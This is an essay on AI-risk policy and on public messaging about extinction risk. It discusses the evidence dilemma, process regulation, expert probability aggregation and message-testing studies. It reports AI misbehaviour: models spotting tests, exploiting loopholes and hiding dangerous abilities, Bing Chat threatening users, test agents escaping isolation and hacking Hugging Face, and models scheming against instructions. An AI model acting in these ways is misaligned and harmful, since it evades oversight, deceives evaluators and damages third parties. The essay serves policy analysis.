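*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem Newsom faced the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It makes no policy recommendations.

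Waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before they release a model.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can also prevent people from gathering it. Much of the evidence is inside companies, which have reasons not to share or even record it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI system that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report explaining the technical and institutional choices behind them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. If a government won't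 require disclosure until it has evidence of danger, and companies withhold that evidence, the government may never get it.

A clean record can mislead officials too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. But nine successes say little about safety. A shuttle that failed on 28% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing nine in a row:

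0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce rules that produce information. They list 15 goals for such rules, including the registration of large models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They judged that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully met only one of these goals, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

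SB 53 serves several of these goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also recommends that governments set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence.

Better information would also change the case for stricter rules. Suppose a restriction costs *K* and would prevent a catastrophe that costs *H*. The danger has a probability *p* of being real, and if it is, officials who wait have a probability *q* of finding out too late. Acting now is cheaper on average than waiting when

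*K* < *p* × (*qH* + (1 − *q*)*K*)

To take invented numbers, if *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%, officials should act now only if the catastrophe would cost more than 46 times as much as the restriction. If reporting rules reduce *q* to 5%, that threshold rises to 181 times. Someone who opposes heavy restrictions might therefore welcome process regulation, because a better chance of a timely warning makes it safer to wait. Extinction would be so costly that the higher threshold might not change the decision, but it could for smaller disasters.

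Defenders of a high standard of evidence often accept part of this argument. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan and Li, wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard if officials pursue "highly committal policy". They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in any of these. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, is stricter. He wants no departure from existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This is the right thing to measure, because restricting a model that only repeats widely available information would prevent nothing. But officials can hardly measure it without the access that process regulation would give them.

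Casper and colleagues are suspicious of some of these demands for evidence. They note that five members of Bommasani's group, including Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs, had company ties that the original article didn't disclose. They also compare today's demands with those of the tobacco industry's defenders, quoting a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

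The best reply is that the evidence against tobacco already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor could have looked up the evidence he was asking for. Nobody has such evidence yet about extinction by AI, so someone who asks for it is right that it is missing, whatever his motives. Officials also need a policy for all warnings, including false ones. If they restricted every technology that some credible expert considered 10% likely to cause a disaster, they would restrict many harmless ones.

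This reply supports a high standard for bans, but it is a weak argument against a duty to report incidents. Complying with such duties does cost money. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible", which is plausible. Independent assessments would cost more, as would documents that a court could compare with those of other developers, but they don't estimate either cost.

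### How officials respond to numbers

Some intelligence agencies avoid numerical probabilities because they fear decision makers will think the numbers are more scientific than they are. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, told its analysts in 2015 not to express likelihood in percentages. If the fear is justified, an official who hears "10%" from Hubinger might act too hastily.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, responded differently to probabilities given in words and in numbers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and others that there was a 65% chance they were. They then rated, on seven-point scales, their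 support for the operation and for waiting for more information.

One group of 199 officials read a single version of the hostage story. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Their support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and aid to local forces. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points across all three stories, which could easily be chance, but by 0.92 points on the version of the hostage story the first group had read. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from one story, though two separate groups reacted to it in nearly the same way. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points overall.

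Neither group of officials showed the haste that the agencies feared. But everyone in the experiment read that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that headlines about Hubinger left out. It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI, since hearing a number might make an official hesitate either to let a company release a model or to stop the release.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had people estimate probabilities themselves, for example that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, largely because they gave more extreme answers. The difference fell to 6% or 8% when the researchers translated the phrases into numbers in other ways, and it was not significant among the better half of the officials. Training seems to help. Friedman (2025)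 reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of it significantly improved judgements in research with 1,894 national security officials.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) recommends distinguishing the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to do this for AI.

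Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank, so at least one side of the die has a star and up to four could. Someone who assumed the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. He then defines

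Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Two people could hold very different opinions and both give Hubinger's figure of 10%. If *C* is 0.10 and *N* is 0.90, the probability and the Plausibility are both 10%. This describes someone who understands the danger well and thinks it is small. If *C* is 0.01, *N* is 0.09 and *I* is 0.90, the probability is still 10%, but the Belief is 1% and the Plausibility is 91%. This describes someone who has little evidence either way. An official might respond to the first opinion with precautions and to the second with research, or with both.

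Lohn also combines the opinions of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| What the rest of each expert's opinion means | How the opinions are combined | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
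| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |

The second and third rows come from multiplying the experts' figures. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which puts catastrophe at 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 3% and Plausibility rises to 32%.

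Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4% because it in effect starts from 50%, so both estimates count as evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts had started from 1% and independently found evidence that took them to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would combine that evidence into a probability of about 81%. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers, and for that situation Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging and here gives about 17%.

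Someone must therefore judge how independent and reliable the experts are, and what they meant. Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as much attempts to "quantify the unknowable" as probabilities are. A high Plausibility is also easy to obtain, because any claim people know little about will have one.

Lohn advises officials to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Officials could then show the answers to the people who bear the burden of their decisions. They should probably avoid the term "Belief" in public, though, because Lohn uses it for the strength of the evidence and many listeners would take it to mean faith.

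### Policies that don't depend on one estimate

Officials can also look for policies that people with very different estimates would support. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Suppose a law costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of whatever risk there is, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive. Both should support the law, because the sceptic should expect it to save about 100,000 lives, at $10,000 each, and the worried participant about 17 million, at $60 each.

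If the law removed only a millionth of the risk, the cost per life would be $100 million for the sceptic and $600,000 for the worried participant, and they would probably disagree about the law. Its effect can therefore matter as much as p(doom), and officials have even less evidence for judging it. They can partly avoid this problem by choosing measures that are also useful for other reasons. Incident reports, for example, help after an ordinary cyberattack, and the outside auditors in the White House accord might too, if companies keep to it. An official can defend such measures without mentioning extinction. But measures that nearly everyone accepts tend to be mild, and mild measures may not be enough if the worried participants are right.

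Companies and governments can also make if-then commitments, which set out in advance what they will do if tests show that a model has a particular ability. A developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until its safeguards block such requests. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach that point can agree to the promise, because she expects it never to hold back a release. The approach comes close to Xing's standard, since officials can point to a measurement when they act.

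Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into law. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Acting because a danger has not been ruled out requires much less evidence than Xing's standard does.

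Somebody still has to choose which abilities matter, how much of an ability is too much and what should happen when a model exceeds that limit. The tests also have to detect those abilities reliably. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it nine times out of ten with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If models learn to recognise the test and hide the ability, so that the test detects only half of the dangerous ones, that chance rises to about 11%. An official who knows only that a model passed can't tell which figure applies.

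## What message tests show about communicating AI risk

A lawmaker who wants AI companies to report accidents needs support from voters and other lawmakers, so she has to describe the danger in a way they find credible. Since 2024, campaigners, market researchers and academics have tested warnings about AI on the public. These tests are closer to Hubinger's situation than the experiments on wording, which used topics like rising seas and football, but most have weaker designs.

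The best way to test whether a message changes minds is to randomly assign people to read either that message or something else, then compare the two groups. If researchers only question the same people before and after reading it, they can't tell how many changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Asking people which of several messages is most convincing shows which one they prefer, but not whether it would change anyone's mind.

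### Arguments and counterarguments

In September 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. One argument, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build highly competent AI systems that pursue their own goals, won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will lose control of the future to these systems.

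In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, for example that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. In the main round, 500 people read the arguments without the counterarguments. 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those percentages represent 100 and 75 people, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The counterarguments therefore seem to have moved people more than the arguments did, although people were not randomly assigned to the two rounds.

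One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. So how compelling people find a message may be a poor guide to whether it affects what they believe. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and with about 45 people per argument, their order could easily change in a repeat.

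The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the results suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Participants had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so someone who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. Saying only "more than 10%" could also lower the estimates of people who already give a higher number.

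The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk also heard counterarguments, but there he could answer them. Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes, such as that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares report that of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

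These people had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room are missing from the comparison because they skipped at least one of the surveys, and anyone who walked out unconvinced would be among them. With no control group and the speaker as co-author, the survey can't show that answering objections works better than listing them. That seems likely, though, and if a speaker leaves objections out, listeners will hear them from someone else.

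### Reading about a catastrophe and writing oneself into one

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying it "thinks" or "decides", affects what people believe about it. They randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets of articles. Four packets described AI neutrally, with or without human terms, and the choice of terms made little or no difference. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. The 97 people who read it changed some of their opinions.

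Hou and colleagues report the evidence for these changes as Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the results are if reading the packet changed opinions than if it didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for whether AI is good or bad for society, where readers became more negative, and 37 for confidence that testing can make AI safe, which fell. The result was inconclusive for whether humans could lose control of AI, the opinion closest to Hubinger's warning.

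Only the result about society is convincing. On testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the questions could explain part of the drop in confidence. They also compared the Doomsday readers' later answers with their earlier ones, not with the answers of people who read the neutral packets. On this evidence, a frightening text can make people think worse of AI without making them more likely to accept that people could lose control of it. If readers do lose confidence in testing, a warning could weaken support for policies that depend on tests.

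The best-designed experiments dealt with dangers other than AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. It asks about their circumstances, drafts an opening and suggests continuations as they write. In one experiment, 1,007 people were randomly assigned to write with the system about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding, to read an expert's story about the value of science, or to write with the system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

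In both experiments, writing the story made the danger feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy support varied more, with a rise of 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security, which puts the typical writer ahead of about 70% of the readers, but only 0.16 for science funding. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared writing about science funding with writing about something unrelated, the effect on support was too small to distinguish from chance. They also changed the policy questions between experiments, so they can't be sure that the subject caused the difference in support. The effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject, much as newcomers changed most at Harvard.

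Campaigners could adapt the system to AI risk, but they should hesitate, because writing about the day an AI takes over their town teaches people nothing about how likely that is. The exercise might work equally well for an alien invasion. Sceptics already suspect that fear of AI comes from films, and the exercise would give them a better reason to think so.

### Extinction against jobs and children

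The Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State tested whether people respond better to warnings about extinction or about more familiar harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports their survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

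Jobs came first, children second, and existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the abstract and the Centre for Future Generations' own summary, existential risk came last in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

People saw each message about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 messages is probably reliable. The ranking of the themes is less reliable, because three messages can't represent everything one could say about extinction. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's other messages as best and worst about equally often.

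The method also doesn't measure how well the messages work overall. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would have persuaded people to contact their representatives. Messages about extinction may have done worse than messages about jobs and still have been better than saying nothing. Respondents also judged only what would move them to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

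Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these mechanisms apply to AI. They also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though nuclear war also threatens everyone's life. They say viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of European and Asian cities. In October 2025, a message about AI escaping control had no such event to refer to.

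### Warnings from authorities and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment, one of them unreleased, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News reports that within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools.

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages before and after these revelations. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women who met on 28 and 29 July, and further groups on 13 and 20 August. The document doesn't name a client or include the number of participants or their scores.

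In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, people on both sides stopped treating catastrophic risk as implausible fearmongering.

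But Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have pre-empted that objection. The two rounds had different participants, who were not randomly assigned, and people in a group influence each other. The incident could plausibly explain the change, but these groups can't establish that it did.

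Participants in the July groups supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a switch for turning AI off in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules.

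Politicians also responded to the break-in. Rep. Lieu's office's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* describes a bill that six House members from both parties proposed days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack in September. The bill may already have been in preparation for months, so the break-in could have affected its timing but not its content.

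The incident is limited evidence about extinction. It shows that agents can get out of a test environment and damage an unrelated company, but not that they would try to kill anyone or that people couldn't stop them. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that AI will permanently escape human control at 1%, and thinks an incident like this is three times as likely if it will as if it won't. She should raise her estimate to about 3%. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic, and an estimate of 3% is compatible with that. Engagious's participants moved from finding a catastrophe implausible to finding it plausible, which may be reasonable or excessive, depending on what they meant by plausible.

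Naming authorities worked poorly in several of these tests. AI Impacts' participants were least moved by expert opinion, and conservatives in the Engagious groups were unimpressed by chief executives. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages on jobs and children did better when they described the risk than when they appealed to consensus. Naming authorities worked better with politicians for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. She found that if she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, she had to prove it at once and lacked the authority to do so. She therefore began with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let lawmakers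 read the list of signatories. One in three lawmakers later supported a campaign statement that mentioned extinction and called for regulation.

These results may not conflict. The list included independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, so a lawmaker who suspected the chief executives of hype could look at other names. The list also opened a 45-minute conversation, whereas for AI Impacts' participants the experts' opinion was the whole argument. García Martínez then explained how developers train AI and described experiments in which models schemed against their instructions. Such examples helped with people like the staffer who told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Politicians may also care more than other people about whom they can cite if a journalist asks why they signed.

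*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that recommends giving ControlAI more money, counts 125 signatories after sixteen months, although people had told the group that no lawmaker would back such strong wording. Nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed after a different opening or without a meeting, and those who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

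The table ranks the tests by how well their designs can show that a message changes people's views.

| Test | Who ran it | People | Comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | University of Michigan researchers | 1,007 and 894 | Random assignment to a personal story, a ready-made story or unrelated writing | Personal stories make a danger feel closer, on subjects other than AI risk |
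| AI Impacts | The research group itself | About 570 | Before and after one argument, with a dummy argument as a control | A short argument moves most people little or not at all |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | New York University and Boston University researchers | 97 | Before and after reading | Some opinions of AI can shift in one sitting |
| Kestin and Soares | The host and the speaker | 89 | Before and after an event | Some people who choose to attend raise their estimates |
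| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation, Centre for Future Generations and Blue State | 1,063 | 18 messages against each other | Which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes a view |
| Engagious | Research firm, client not named | Not given | Two rounds with different scripts | Which ideas deserve a proper experiment |
| García Martínez | ControlAI | More than 70 lawmakers | None | Some lawmakers will publicly endorse a blunt warning |

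### Whether to lead with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners begin with jobs, children and relationships. They hope that public anger over harms such as a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide will lead to laws on independent audits, testing before release and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

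A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs is concealing her main reason for campaigning. If her listeners find out, they may decide she would say whatever works and discount everything else she says. Critics like Sacks already claim that a hidden movement is behind the push for regulation, and she would be proving them partly right. She may also get laws that don't address the risk she fears. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about children could end with age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

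Concealment could also leave her supporters unable to defend her policy. García Martínez points out that lawmakers have to explain in their own words why they back a campaign. A lawmaker who signed up to protect jobs will struggle to explain why the same law should cover a model's ability to escape from a test.

Many people worry about both extinction and harm to teenagers, and a speaker has to start with one of them. Engagious's script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, but it later included the claim that AI by itself could threaten humans, so its listeners heard the whole case. That seems fair if the speaker has good evidence for the nearer harms and would support the proposed law even if they were the only ones. Leaving out extinction would be fair only if the speaker's proposals don't depend on it. The six policies in the Engagious groups might meet that condition. Hindustan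 Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Coxon mentioned a temporary ban on improving AI models. That ban would be much harder to justify without the risk of extinction.

Someone with Hubinger's worry would be more honest starting with the Hugging Face incident than with jobs, because the incident has already happened and is a small example of the kind of failure he fears.

### Hubinger's warning rewritten

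A fuller version of his post might read as follows.

> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. I think the risk from present models is low. But AI is helping to build more capable AI faster than we expected, and we don't yet have a plan for controlling systems far more capable than people. If this continues and governments don't intervene, I think there is a 10% to 30% chance, most likely about 15%, that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. That is my own judgement, not the result of a formula, and many experts give lower numbers. I base it on what I have seen in tests and on arguments about how more capable systems would behave. Some security experts say that incidents like this one call for tighter oversight, not panic. I will lower my estimate if oversight makes escapes rarer as models improve,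 and raise it if models get better at hiding misbehaviour from testers. Governments should make companies report every such incident and let independent experts test the most powerful models before release, so that we find failures while we can still repair them. If the tests show that we can't control the next generation of models, companies should stop building it.

The statements about present models, faster self-improvement and the missing plan are Hubinger's. The following details are invented, and a real speaker would have to supply his own: the 30% upper limit, the most likely value, the basis for the estimate, the condition about governments, the observations that would change his mind, and the policies.

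The condition changes the meaning of the number. Suppose that Hubinger's 10% already allows for an even chance that governments step in and halve the risk. His estimate for a world in which they don't would then be *x*, where

0.5*x* + 0.5(*x*/2) = 10%

which gives about 13%. A speaker who adds a condition therefore has to work out the estimate again and can't simply attach the condition to the old figure.

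Some of the changes have support from experiments, but none has a randomised test with a warning about extinction by AI.

| Change to the warning | Tested or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with something that happened | Tested informally on AI risk | The Engagious groups, whose script changed in other ways too |
| Names the event and a date | Inferred | Lets people compare estimates and see later whether the deadline has passed |
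| States the conditions next to the number | Inferred | Newspapers dropped conditions that Hubinger gave elsewhere |
| Replaces ">10%" with a range and a most likely value | Tested on other subjects | Studies of official statistics, sea levels and numerical ranges |
| Explains how he made the estimate | Partly tested on another subject | Kim's articles on sea levels explained a method, but none admitted that a number was a judgement |
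| Mentions a counterargument and responds to it | Inferred | AI Impacts' poll and the Harvard event, which differed in many other ways |
| Says what would change the estimate | Inferred | Gives sceptics a way to hold him to it |
| Names specific policies and why they would help | Partly tested on AI risk | Engagious found support for reporting and testing, but didn't test the explanation or a halt |

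The new version is around 200 words, several times as long as the original, and most people would still see it in a headline. The date and the condition are therefore in the same sentence as the percentage, where an editor is less likely to cut them. A reader who stops after the first sentence might also think that the break-in proves the rest, so the sentence about present models comes immediately after it.

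A researcher could test the rewrite by randomly assigning people to read Hubinger's original post, the new version, the new version without the Hugging Face incident, or an article on another subject. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. If explaining a warning about AI helps as little as it did in Kim's study of sea levels, where *d* was about 0.13, that means roughly 930 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 would need only about 390.

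She should also test whether people are responding to the evidence or just to the mention of danger. Another group could read the same warning with an account of a real test in which the agents stayed where they were supposed to. If that group's estimates rose as much as the others', the Hugging Face incident would have had no more effect than AI Impacts' argument about music.
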